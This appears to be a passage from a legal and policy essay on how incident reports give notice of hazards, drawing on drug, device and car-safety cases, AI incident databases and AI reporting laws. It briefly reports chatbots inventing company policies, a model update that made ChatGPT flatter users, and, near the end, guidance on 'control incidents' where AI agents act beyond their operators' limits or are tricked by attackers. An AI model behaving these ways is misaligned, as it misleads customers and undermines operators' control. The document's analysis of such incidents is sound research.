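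A high reporting ratio made no clear difference to the committee's decision. The committee changed the product information for 56% of the signals with disproportionate reporting and 60% of those without. Analysts probably use the ratio earlier, to choose which signals the committee should review. A plausible biological mechanism mattered much more. The committee made changes for 73% of the signals that had one and 39% of those that did not. For example, in the assessment of a suspected link between two arthritis drugs and brain tumours, one point against the link was that the drugs' molecules were probably too large to pass from the blood into the brain. A change was also more likely if the harm was serious, the drug was no more than five years old, or at least three kinds of evidence pointed the same way.

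A deployer could sort AI incident reports in a similar way. In place of a plausible mechanism, the clinic would look for a reason to think that its own chatbot shares the reported fault, such as that it runs on the same underlying model as the system in the report.

Other studies similarly show how much regulators rely on reports. Singh and Loke (2012), in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, cite a review that found that about two-thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009, including withdrawals and boxed warnings (its most prominent kind), relied on spontaneous reports. In Spain, Montané and Santesmases (2023), in *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency*, counted 92 alerts over seven years. Spontaneous reports were the sole source for 30 of them, compared with 16 for clinical trials and 8 for observational studies.

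Most of these actions left the product on the market. The Spanish alerts led to changes in product information in 45% of cases and withdrawal in 9%. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) found that 148 of 214 American drugs for rare diseases had at least one safety-related label change after approval, but none was permanently withdrawn for safety reasons. The FDA suspended one, the leukaemia drug ponatinib, because of dangerous blood clots, but let it return after two months because the benefits for a narrow group of patients outweighed the risk.

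This roughly matches Hand's formula. Adding a sentence to a label takes little effort, so a few credible reports can justify it, whereas withdrawing a drug takes a treatment away from the people it helps. Drug regulators routinely act on anecdotes, so a deployer can hardly dismiss incident reports as anecdotes, at least when the precaution is as easy as a label change.

Reports are most convincing when the harm is very rare without the product. Soon after the epilepsy drug felbamate went on sale, doctors reported aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells, at several times the rate found in earlier populations. Any unreported cases would make the true rate even higher. If the reported cases alone exceed the number expected without the drug, and the diagnoses are sound, regulators can act without knowing how many cases went unreported.

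### Whether warnings change what doctors do

The main review of American drug warnings, *Impact of FDA drug risk communications on health care utilization and health behaviors* (Dusetzina, Higashi, Dorsey and colleagues, 2012), combined 49 studies covering 16 medicines or classes of medicine and found mixed results. Some warnings, especially those about one specific drug, had strong and immediate effects, but many had a delayed effect or none. *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, an American health research agency's summary of the review, adds that when use fell sharply among patients at risk, it sometimes also fell, though by less, among patients who were not at risk.

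The effect of an FDA advisory also seems to depend on what it asks doctors to do. According to *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*, a study of anaemia drugs, earlier research found that advisories often reduced the use of a drug but increased the monitoring of patients only briefly. They also had more effect on whether patients started a drug than on whether they stayed on it. Monitoring is more work than prescribing something else, and it has to continue for as long as the patient takes the drug. If a clinic responds to an AI incident report by telling staff to monitor a chatbot, they may likewise do so only briefly.

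A simple before-and-after comparison overstates a warning's effect if prescriptions were already falling. A better method is to fit a trend to the years before the warning and look for a sudden drop or a change of direction afterwards. Guthrie, Clark and colleagues (2013), in *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing*, applied this method to data from 87 Scottish practices to study two British warnings about giving antipsychotics to people with dementia. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, which examined a warning about the bladder drug mirabegron, notes that studies with stronger designs tend to find smaller or more mixed effects.

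Warnings can also do harm. In 2003 the FDA began warning that antidepressants might be associated with suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people. It added a boxed warning for patients under 18 in 2005 and extended it to young adults in 2007. The warnings were meant to get doctors to monitor these patients more closely. *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 studies of what followed. According to HCPLive's *Youth Reluctant to Seek Mental Health Care Post-Black-Box Warning on Antidepressants*, the review found that monitoring did not improve, young people used antidepressants less, and suicide attempts increased.

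The American Pharmacists Association's *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* describes declines among adults too, although the warnings did not apply to them. It also mentions an organisation that tried to increase monitoring by requiring approval before each refill. New prescriptions with any refills fell by about half.

Suicide attempts have many causes, so an increase after a warning does not prove that the warning caused it. Singh and Loke also point out that the antidepressant warning was based on combined data from clinical trials. The case is evidence about what warnings can do, whatever their source, but it does not show that spontaneous reports mislead regulators.

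The stop-smoking drug varenicline offers a better example of a warning that came from reports. Singh and Loke cite its suspected link to suicide as an example of the unusual harms that spontaneous reports can reveal. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* found that prescribing in the American veterans' health system fell after the FDA's warnings, and that use in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, fell by 38%. The study could not separate the effect of the FDA's warnings from that of safety messages from the veterans' system itself. In 2016 the FDA removed the boxed warning after a large trial found no significant increase in psychiatric harm. Some smokers who avoided the drug in the meantime presumably kept smoking.

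The burden of a precaution therefore includes any benefit people lose because of it. If the clinic reads about missed emergencies and switches off its chatbot, some patients will call a nurse, but others will get no advice at two in the morning. A court that applied Hand's formula should count that lost advice against switching off the chatbot.

### Power morcellators

A power morcellator cuts tissue into small pieces with a spinning blade, so a surgeon can remove it through a small incision. Gynaecologists used morcellators to treat fibroids, which are benign growths in the uterus. If a woman also had a hidden uterine cancer, the blade could spread it through her abdomen.

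GAO's *Cancer Risk Led FDA to Warn Against Certain Uses of Power Morcellators* (2017), an audit by Congress's investigative agency, explains why the warning came so late. The FDA had known that the device could spread tissue since it cleared the first morcellator for sale in 1991, but it thought hidden cancers were very rare. Published estimates ranged from 1 in 1,000 women to 1 in 10,000. In 2012, a study of 1,091 morcellations at one hospital found a rate nine times higher than the 1 in 10,000 that doctors were quoting to patients.

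The FDA received no report of a cancer being spread until December 2013, about the same time as the first news stories. Amy Reed's case drew attention to the problem. She and her husband, Hooman Noorchashm, both physicians, campaigned together. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FDA lax oversight put women at risk of cancer* says the FDA began studying the risk only after the couple came forward.

Staff at two hospitals and a physicians' group told the auditors that doctors would not have reported such cases before because the morcellator had cut up and removed tissue as it was supposed to, so the spread of a cancer did not look like a device problem. In December 2015 the FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals linked to harm from morcellators or another device. It found that some had broken the rules by not filing required reports of deaths or serious injuries or by having no adequate procedure for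 filing them. By September 2016 the FDA had identified 285 reports of cancer spread by morcellators, of which less than 2% came from hospitals and similar facilities.

The same gap could easily arise with chatbots. If a triage tool tells a breathless patient to see a doctor in two days, staff who think of incidents as malfunctions may never report it, because the tool did not crash or display an error message.

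The FDA moved quickly once the reports arrived. In April 2014 it estimated that about 1 in 350 women having surgery for fibroids had a hidden sarcoma, and it discouraged using the device in that surgery. In November it warned against using the device on most women having the surgery and recommended a boxed warning. The reports mainly prompted the FDA to calculate the estimate, which it based on nine earlier studies. Someone could have produced at least a rough version years before.

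In response, surgeons reduced their use of power morcellators from 13.5% of minimally invasive hysterectomies to under 3% by early 2015. That is about 1,050 fewer morcellations for every 10,000 such operations. On the FDA's estimate, about three of the women who avoided morcellation would have had a hidden sarcoma. On the estimate a professional society preferred, between 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 2,000, the number would be fewer than one.

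Some of the women would have had open surgery instead, which has its own dangers, but the study that measured the decline found no increase in complications from abdominal hysterectomies. The warning therefore probably prevented some harm, though this conclusion is calculated from assumed risks, and nobody counted the cancers that did not spread. Only five of the 285 reports concerned events after November 2014. This may be a sign that the warning worked, but such cancers may take time to be discovered, and publicity had prompted people to report old cases.

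### Essure

The FDA approved the contraceptive implant Essure in November 2002, based on studies that did not compare it with any other method. Zou and colleagues give the later dates. By 2013 doctors worldwide had carried out more than 750,000 Essure procedures. A 2015 study found that women with the implant were about ten times as likely to need another operation within a year as women who had keyhole sterilisation. The FDA ordered a comparative safety study in February 2016 and issued final guidance on a boxed warning that October. It restricted sales in April 2018, and the manufacturer, Bayer, stopped selling Essure in the United States at the end of that year. Doctors had up to another year to implant devices they had already bought.

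The first boxed warning came about fourteen years after approval, although the manufacturer had received thousands of complaints by 2013. Few of those complaints reached the FDA, so the delay is partly a failure of reporting. The FDA had required the warning and the study before reports surged in 2018, so the surge cannot have caused either. The comparison with keyhole sterilisation may have mattered more, because it showed doctors and regulators how often patients needed another operation after each procedure, which the complaints could not show.

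Bayer said it was withdrawing Essure because demand had fallen sharply. If so, public complaints may have done more than regulation to take it off the market, by discouraging women and their doctors from choosing it. The withdrawal spared later patients any injury from Essure, but whether they were better off depends on what they chose instead. If most of them had keyhole sterilisation, the 2015 study suggests they needed fewer repeat operations than they would have with Essure.

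### The General Motors ignition switch

American car regulators had many reports about a deadly fault in several General Motors models, but missed it for a decade. If a driver's knee knocked the keys, the ignition could slip out of the "run" position. This shut down the engine, disabled the airbags, and made the power steering and brakes fail. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014. By June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

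The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) audited what the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had known. The records began in 2003, and several described the fault clearly. But GM and NHTSA's contractors filed them under different headings.

| Date | What the record described | Where it was filed |
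|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A Saturn Ion's engine shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys | "Unknown or Other" and headlight switch |
| March 2005 | A Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a highway when a GM employee's knee hit the key holder | Engine and engine cooling |
| February 2007 | A GM service bulletin described keys turning by accident | Steering |
| May 2007 | A Pontiac Solstice turned off several times when a GM employee's knee hit items on the key ring | Electrical |

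While investigating a fatal crash of a Cobalt, a Wisconsin state trooper searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints of the ignition turning off while the car was moving, three of which mentioned a knee or leg. The trooper concluded in a February 2007 report that the key had probably turned and prevented the airbags from deploying. GM passed the report to NHTSA that June, but neither of the two NHTSA employees who reviewed it noted the link between the ignition and the airbags.

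In November 2007 an NHTSA panel considered a proposal to investigate airbag failures in the Cobalt and the Ion. The proposal listed 29 crashes and four deaths. The panel declined to investigate and did not record why. Staff later said the panel had blamed unbelted drivers and cars leaving the road. An airbag investigator had also found a complaint rate similar to that of comparable cars. The panel wanted somebody to keep monitoring the problem, but the employee responsible left in 2008 and nobody took over. In 2010 another employee suggested reopening the question but dropped the idea because the complaint rate was falling.

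Comparing rates failed here because airbags can fail for many reasons. A car can have an ordinary number of airbag complaints even when many share an unusual and fixable cause that only the descriptions would reveal. Reading those descriptions was hard at NHTSA, where in 2014 one employee did the first screening of about 330 complaints a day, spent a few seconds on each, and set aside roughly 90%.

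The trooper had a much easier task, with a wrecked car to examine and a good idea of what to search for. An injured person's lawyer who finds the crucial report in a public database has the same advantage, because the accident shows which words to type. Courts should ask whether a reasonable organisation would have typed those words beforehand, and whether the report would have appeared under the heading it chose. The clinic would have an obvious reason to search for missed emergencies before launching a triage chatbot, but a hospital that owns ten thousand devices has no such obvious place to start.

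### Whether fewer people get hurt

A single trooper found the ignition switch hazard in the reports, which supports the claim that reports can reveal hazards, but the case also shows that they do not guarantee action. Overall, there is good evidence that reports help people discover hazards, especially rare and distinctive ones, though they can fail badly when nobody recognises the harm as an incident. There is also good evidence that they prompt regulators to act, since many label changes are based on little else. The evidence that reporting reduces harm is weak, mainly because few researchers have tried to measure the effect.

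Fan and colleagues conclude that regulators took timely action on drugs for rare diseases "to ensure patient safety", but their study counted label changes, not injuries. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* notes that there are relatively few evaluations of regulatory action of any kind. It suggests measuring strokes and uncontrolled high blood pressure, as well as prescriptions, after the mirabegron warning.

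*Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* is one of the few studies to compare harm before and after a warning, in this case one that Canada's health ministry issued in November 2007 about rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. The rate of adverse events, including serious ones, apparently fell afterwards. However, use of the drug had peaked in May 2007, when a widely publicised analysis of clinical trials linked it to heart attacks, and had already dropped substantially by October. The study could not establish whether the warning had any additional effect.

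The patients most at risk may also have been the first to stop taking rosiglitazone, which would lower the rate among those who kept taking it even if the drug was no safer. A full study would also need to track how the patients who switched fared on other drugs. Because the warning came from clinical trials rather than incident reports, even a clear improvement would not have shown that reporting saves lives.

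Counting reports also cannot show whether drugs and devices became safer. Mishali, Sheffer and Negev (2026), in *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*, found that reports to Israel's health ministry rose from 406 to 874 a year. They could not say whether devices had become more dangerous, because they had no figures on use and people's reporting habits had changed. They suspect that the pandemic caused a dip in 2020 and the war caused another in 2024. *Communicating dermatologic drug safety* (2026) describes a similar rise for dapsone, an antibiotic that doctors have prescribed since the 1940s. Reports about it stayed low for decades, then climbed from the early 2000s to a peak in the early 2020s, although the drug itself had not changed.

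If a reporting programme halves the number of injuries but triples the share that staff report, the number of reports rises by 50%. Researchers therefore have to count injuries another way, such as by reviewing patients' medical records. Even then, a long-term fall in injuries is not enough to show that reporting caused it. Citing aviation's reporting scheme as evidence has the same problem, because flying became safer for many reasons at once.

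The most convincing test would be a randomised trial. Researchers could recruit several hundred hospitals and draw lots to decide which receive a monthly summary of reports about equipment they own, along with a person to act on it. The others would receive the same help a year later. If the first group had fewer injuries in that year, the trial would show that reading the reports prevented injuries. The result would also be the most useful evidence for a court, because it would show how much harm a hospital could expect to prevent by reading the reports.

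A cheaper study could use the FDA's 2019 release of 5.7 million hidden incidents. The release revealed far more reports than the public had seen before for some devices, such as surgical staplers, but hardly any for others. Researchers could check insurance records to see whether injuries and repeat operations then fell more for the devices with many newly revealed reports. They would have to account for the news coverage and anything else that changed at the same time, including the FDA's own warnings about staplers.

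Either study would need to be large because serious failures are rare. Suppose researchers ran the trial in clinics whose triage chatbots make 40 serious errors per million conversations, and reading incident reports would let clinics prevent half of them. The researchers would need about 1.2 million conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each clinic handles 20,000 conversations a year, they would need to follow about 120 clinics in total for a year, and more if errors cluster in particular clinics.

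## What existing AI incident records could prove

No incident database on the scale of MAUDE covers AI in general. A company that wants to know how systems like its own have failed can search three main public collections: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, and the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). All three rely heavily on press reports, but they have different rules about what to include, so the same search can find a relevant incident in one and nothing in another.

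| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Incident numbers up to 1828 (November 2026) | About 17,629 incidents and hazards (September 2026) | 905 entries (May 2024) |
| Sources | News, court filings, official notices, company statements | News articles | Mostly news and trade media |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Harm, or an event that could plausibly lead to it | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation |
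| Editing | Editors review public submissions | Software sorts the news and adds AI-written explanations | Reviewers check public submissions |
| Links between similar events | Variants, related incidents, a text-similarity tool | Groups articles about the same event | Shared labels for sector, technology and purpose |

### What gets into the collections

Editors of the AI Incident Database check five things about each submission: whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether it helped cause the harm, whether there was real harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is good enough. According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, that is a near miss, but if the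 robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, it usually isn't.

If a chatbot gives a wrong answer and nobody relies on it, the AI Incident Database's editors normally file it as an "issue", their word for a hazard that has not yet caused an incident. They also tend to exclude errors that people find only in testing. The Mount Sinai study of ChatGPT Health would therefore probably not count as an incident there, although the OECD monitor classed it as one. A clinic that searched the database only for incidents could miss the study.

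The OECD's collection is much larger partly because it includes events that could plausibly cause harm as well as those that did. For example, the OECD monitor classed a news story about a contract for AI mine detection as a hazard because the system could plausibly cause harm if it malfunctioned, although nothing had gone wrong. A lawyer who told a jury that the OECD had recorded more than 17,000 cases of harm would therefore be misreading the total.

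AIAAIC also covers controversies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* cites an entry about Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images, which may or may not be an incident, depending on the definition. In 2024 AIAAIC published its entries as a free spreadsheet but showed its data on harms only to premium members. A court asking what a clinic would have found in a quick free search should leave out the data on harms.

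A few people strongly influence what the AI Incident Database contains. By May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of its incidents. The 148 entries added from May to July 2026 include a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton noticed manipulated election videos there, read back through the local press, and added older cases that foreign media had missed (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Atherton cautions that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs. Of the 148 entries, 64 concerned scams, political influence or sexual imagery, so a clinic could skip those 64.

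### Reports, incidents and variants

In the AI Incident Database, a report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident is the editors' short summary of one event, with every report about that event attached. The entry on Air Canada's chatbot has six reports, all about the same passenger, so counting them as six warnings would count the same event six times.

If Air Canada's chatbot had misled a second passenger about the same fares, the editors could have filed that as a variant of the first incident, because the system, the causes and the harm would have been much the same. A similar mistake by another airline's chatbot would be a new incident. If the mechanism was different, or the editors do not know which system was involved, Atherton and McGregor advise a looser "related incident" link, which does not prove a common cause.

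The rule for variants resembles the courts' test of substantial similarity but is stricter about how closely the products must match. In the hernia mesh cases, Judge Sargus admitted reports about other products that shared the part the patient blamed. Two chatbots built on the same model could pass that test without being variants, so the clinic could not keep an incident out of evidence just because the database lists it separately.

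The variant label also does not prove what went wrong, because the editors work from public allegations and do not investigate them. According to a note on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1453* (2026), variants, unlike other incidents, need not have been reported anywhere else. A variant could therefore rest on one user's account, and a judge would want to see the evidence behind it.

The database's software for finding similar incidents can return poor matches. Incident 1453 is the brief with invented quotations in *Fletcher v. Experian*. The three "similar incidents" on its page are a case of defamation by a search engine's autocomplete and two wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. The page lists none of the database's many other briefs with invented citations as similar.

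Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tried to improve a related tool, which ranks existing incidents by how well they match a new report. They tested it on 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. Models that compare the meaning of texts did better than those that compare words, and using the full description as well as the title improved the results by 15 to 25 percentage points. The software would help editors avoid creating two entries for one event, but a court could not use it to decide whether two different events were alike, because it was trained only to recognise reports of the same event.

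A deployer may do better by searching for what a system was meant to do. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) calls searching by vendor or tool name the most obvious approach and the least reliable. A popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated uses, while the most relevant incident may involve a different model. Trustible, which sells AI governance software and employs Kornilova, uses a language model to write a statement of the system's purpose for each incident, as someone might have written it before launch. Other software then compares these statements with the customer's plans. The clinic would search for systems that tell patients how urgently they need care.

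Kornilova and her coauthors give no figures for how accurate the matches are. Even a good match shows only that two systems do the same job, and they may fail for different reasons. The clinic can use such a match to decide what to test, but it's weaker evidence in court, where the patient would still need some reason to think the clinic's chatbot shared the fault.

The incident date in a database entry also doesn't show when the public could have learned of the incident. Heather Hersh seems to have filed her brief in *Fletcher* in early September 2025. The entry's incident date is 18 December, when the court demanded an explanation, but the editors created the entry four months later, on 18 April 2026, though Reuters had reported the fine in February. The gap can be much longer. An entry alleging that an AI-enabled navigation system contributed to a patient's stroke during sinus surgery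 in May 2023 was added only in mid-2026, so no hospital could have learned of the case from it in 2024.

### Missing causes

Press reports usually describe the harm better than the cause. *From Incidents to Insights*, a University of Cambridge study, examined the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025. It agrees with critics that media reports generally lack the technical detail developers need to avoid repeating a mistake. That detail tends to be available only when public authorities have investigated an accident. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, another researcher was able to identify 24 separate sources of risk, largely because regulators had published their findings.

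The database's editors had hoped that companies would explain what went wrong, and in 2023 they began tagging such responses. The Cambridge researchers found 163 tagged reports, attached to 48 incidents, but only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had made on its own initiative. Most of the others recorded what victims, legislators and other people did, or quoted a company's reply to a journalist. None of the five official statements explained what the company had learned or would do differently.

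*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives a customer-service example that shows why the cause of an incident matters. An AI agent looks up customers' past orders before advising them. Sometimes the order system rejects a lookup because the agent has made too many requests, and the agent gives generic advice instead. The customer sees only a bad answer, but the agent's activity log would show the failed lookup, which the company could fix without changing the AI model.

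Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of such incidents into three groups:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions.
- Contextual factors come from the particular task, the agent's tools and the information it receives.
- Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

To tell these apart, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system, and details of the tools it used. Public databases rarely have any of this, because reporting is voluntary and logs may contain private information. Sometimes even the developer is unsure of the cause. When an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had seemed beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause it.

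Even when the cause of an incident is unknown, a report can show a deployer which situations to test, and some precautions still work. The clinic's nurse could call back a breathless patient without knowing why the chatbot had told the patient to wait. But without knowing the cause, the clinic would have more trouble judging whether its own product was likely to make the same mistake.

### AI medical devices in MAUDE

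Early counts of software events in MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports, were small even though manufacturers have to report device failures. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 among the 5.1 million events from 2015 to 2019. It counted only devices that consist entirely of software, which it identified from the word "software" in their product codes, so it would have missed AI built into a scanner or a pump.

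*More than algorithms* (David Lyell and colleagues, 2023) classified 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 on devices that use machine learning. It found that 93% involved a problem with the device and 7% a problem with how people used it, but the problems in use were about four times as likely to harm someone. The data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. A triage chatbot's input data is whatever the patient types, so a report without it would omit a common source of problems.

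The best figure on how often reports show whether the AI was at fault comes from *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024), which reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. In 108 of them (25%), the problem was potentially related to the AI. Another 148 (35%) did not contain enough information to tell. In the remaining 40% or so, the AI was apparently not the problem.

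If a hospital found 100 reports about an AI device and Handley's proportions held, about 25 might involve the AI, and it would be unclear whether another 35 did. The number of errors by the AI could therefore be anywhere from almost none to about 60. The reports could still put the hospital on notice that the device as a whole had problems, which matters because a loose cable can injure a patient just as an algorithm can.

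*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined reports on roughly 950 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023. It concluded, more generally, that the existing reporting system is insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective. Part of the difficulty is that AI can become less accurate without breaking, for example when a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. A doctor may then see nothing to report, like the surgeons whose morcellators worked as intended.

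### Chatbots that invent company policy

Customer-service chatbots that make up company rules are a good test of what the records could prove. Many kinds of business use such chatbots, and nobody needs technical knowledge to understand the mistake. The collections contain at least two clear cases, and the trade press later described a wider problem:

- **February 2024:** A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's false statement about bereavement fares. The OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024) is dated 15 February, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 639* covers the same dispute.
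- **April 2025:** Users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found themselves unexpectedly logged out. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*, a support chatbot called Sam justified this with a login policy that did not exist, and some customers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.
- **July 2026:** PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), in a publication about the payments industry, reported that chatbots sometimes fill gaps with invented answers that sound like policy, and that courts, regulators and insurers were making businesses pay.

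A search for support chatbots also turns up less relevant cases. In one from May 2026, Meta's AI support chatbot reportedly let people take over well-known Instagram accounts. The fault is in security, so the case provides little evidence about chatbots inventing policies.

Suppose an online furniture shop uses a chatbot to answer questions about returns. The chatbot tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a sofa, when the limit is 14, and she loses the price she paid. Should the shop have known that this could happen?

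If the shop launched the chatbot in January 2024, the records would not have helped the customer. Air Canada's chatbot had already given Jake Moffatt a false answer, but the ruling in his case had not come out. The shop might have heard that chatbots invent legal cases, which made some kind of false answer foreseeable. The customer could still sue as Moffatt did, by arguing that the shop should have checked the chatbot against its own returns policy.

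By mid-2024, one well-publicised case had involved exactly this kind of mistake. A large retailer with a legal department should have known about it by then. The answer is less clear for a shop with six employees, because one case shows that an error is possible but gives hardly any idea of how often it happens.

The Cursor case makes the shop's ignorance much harder to excuse. It involved a different company, product and kind of question, which suggests that the problem was not peculiar to Air Canada. The news also reached people who run customer service. In *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, Fisher (2025) covered the case for a trade publication on 21 April and asked readers how accurate their own chatbots were. Fortune quoted the head of a security company who connected the case with Air Canada, so the shop did not have to discover the similarity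 for itself.

On this evidence, it is reasonable to expect any business launching such a chatbot from summer 2025 onward to know of the hazard. The shop could have found both cases in a few minutes of searching. A shop whose chatbot was already running should be allowed a few months to test it. After July 2026, even a small shop would struggle to explain why it had never considered the problem.

These dates depend more on the press than on the databases, since the news stories came first and reached more people. The databases mainly help people who look later, by keeping the cases in one place after news coverage fades.

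Knowing about the hazard would not oblige the shop to take every possible precaution. Suppose the chatbot has 50,000 conversations a year, invents a policy in one of every 200, and costs the customer $20 on average when it does, for a total loss of $5,000 a year. If spending $1,000 on testing and corrections would prevent half of this loss, Hand's formula would require the shop to spend it, but not to pay someone to read every answer.

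Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the company's written policy, while Cursor's invented a rule where the company had none. A shop that compared its chatbot's answers only with its written policies could miss the second kind of error. It should also ask the chatbot questions that the policies don't answer, and check that the chatbot says so or passes the customer to a person.

### Changing models and famous companies

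The shop might reply that the old cases involved old technology. Air Canada's chatbot gave its answer in November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and developers now replace their models every few months. Atherton and McGregor also warn against assuming that a product named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026.

That is a good objection to estimating today's error rate from old incidents, but a weaker answer to a claim that the shop never checked. The same kind of mistake had appeared in two chatbots more than two years apart, and the trade press was still describing it in 2026. The shop could also test the version it was about to use. If that version answered 300 typical questions without inventing a policy, its error rate on such questions would probably be below 1%. This would be much better evidence than a news story about a discontinued chatbot, although a 1% error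 rate over 50,000 conversations a year would still mean 500 errors.

Another objection is that the records over-represent famous companies. The Cambridge study found that large technology companies had developed or deployed the AI in 35% of the incidents. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, so they are more likely to cover an airline that loses in court because of its chatbot than a furniture shop that quietly refunds a customer. The database's rules add to the imbalance, because they normally exclude cases where a chatbot invented a policy but nobody relied on it.

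This bias makes it impossible to say how often chatbots invent policies, or whether small companies have more trouble with them than large ones. It does little to help the shop argue that it lacked notice, because a story about Air Canada is easier to come across than one about an unknown shop, and nothing about the mistake depended on the airline's fame. The bias would be a better excuse if the hazard mainly affected small businesses, because the hazard might then never have reached a database.

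The shop's customer can point to real people who lost money, but nobody knows the error rate. The clinic's patient can cite the error rate measured in the Mount Sinai study, though that study used invented patients, and real ones may describe their symptoms differently.

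## How AI incident reporting could be designed to give notice

The clinic and the furniture shop rely on journalists to learn how other companies' chatbots fail, because hardly anyone has to report such failures where a clinic or a shop could read about them. In the September Reuters guide *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad American duty on AI developers to tell the public about dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

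Europe, California and New York have narrower reporting laws, and the reports go mainly to officials who keep them confidential. A confidential report cannot by itself put another organisation on notice. The clinic might still not find it after searching as carefully as a court could require.

### Who has to report what

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | How other deployers could learn of it |
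|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | National authorities | If the provider or an authority tells them |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | If the developer or an authority tells them |
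| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summary |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised annual summary, from 2028 |
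| Federal guidance of October 2026 | Organisations that train or test advanced AI agents | Control incidents and near misses | None in law, because the guidance is voluntary | Affected parties, the government and the public | If the developer chooses to publish |

Article 73 of the AI Act comes closest to covering the clinic's problem, because harm to a single patient can trigger it and the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. If the chatbot is also a medical device, most injury reports fall under the European device rules instead. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but European lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 will probably have little effect until those duties apply.

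The Act also requires a provider that finds its high-risk system breaks the rules to correct it and inform deployers. A European clinic may therefore hear about a fault in its chatbot, but nobody has to warn another clinic that uses a rival product with the same fault.

The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. It covers only models that the Act treats as posing a systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice adds fixed deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to a person's health.

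California and New York regulate frontier developers, meaning companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under New York's law, the public will see little of what these developers report. The New York State Legislature's *Reporting* (2026), the section of the RAISE Act on incidents, makes a developer's report "exempt from disclosure under article six of the public officers law", which is the state's Freedom of Information Law. The office that receives the report may pass it to other agencies, and must consider sending it to the attorney general. From 2028, the office will write an annual report with anonymised totals for the governor and legislative leaders. If a model fails in January 2027, a clinic might read a year later that an incident had occurred, without learning which model was involved.

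The exemption keeps reports from the public, but it is not a privilege in court. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill that amended the law, creates no new right to sue but leaves existing rights and remedies in place. An injured person could therefore probably still demand the developer's copy of the report in a lawsuit. If so, writing a candid report exposes the developer to legal risk without giving other organisations notice of the incident.

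Guidance from the federal standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) is broader. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. An attacker tricking the agent into misbehaving is a different kind of incident. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

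The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test such agents, although NSA (2026) encourages everyone who uses the agents to adopt it. The last three of its ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. A developer that followed all three could give other companies real notice, but no law requires it to do so.

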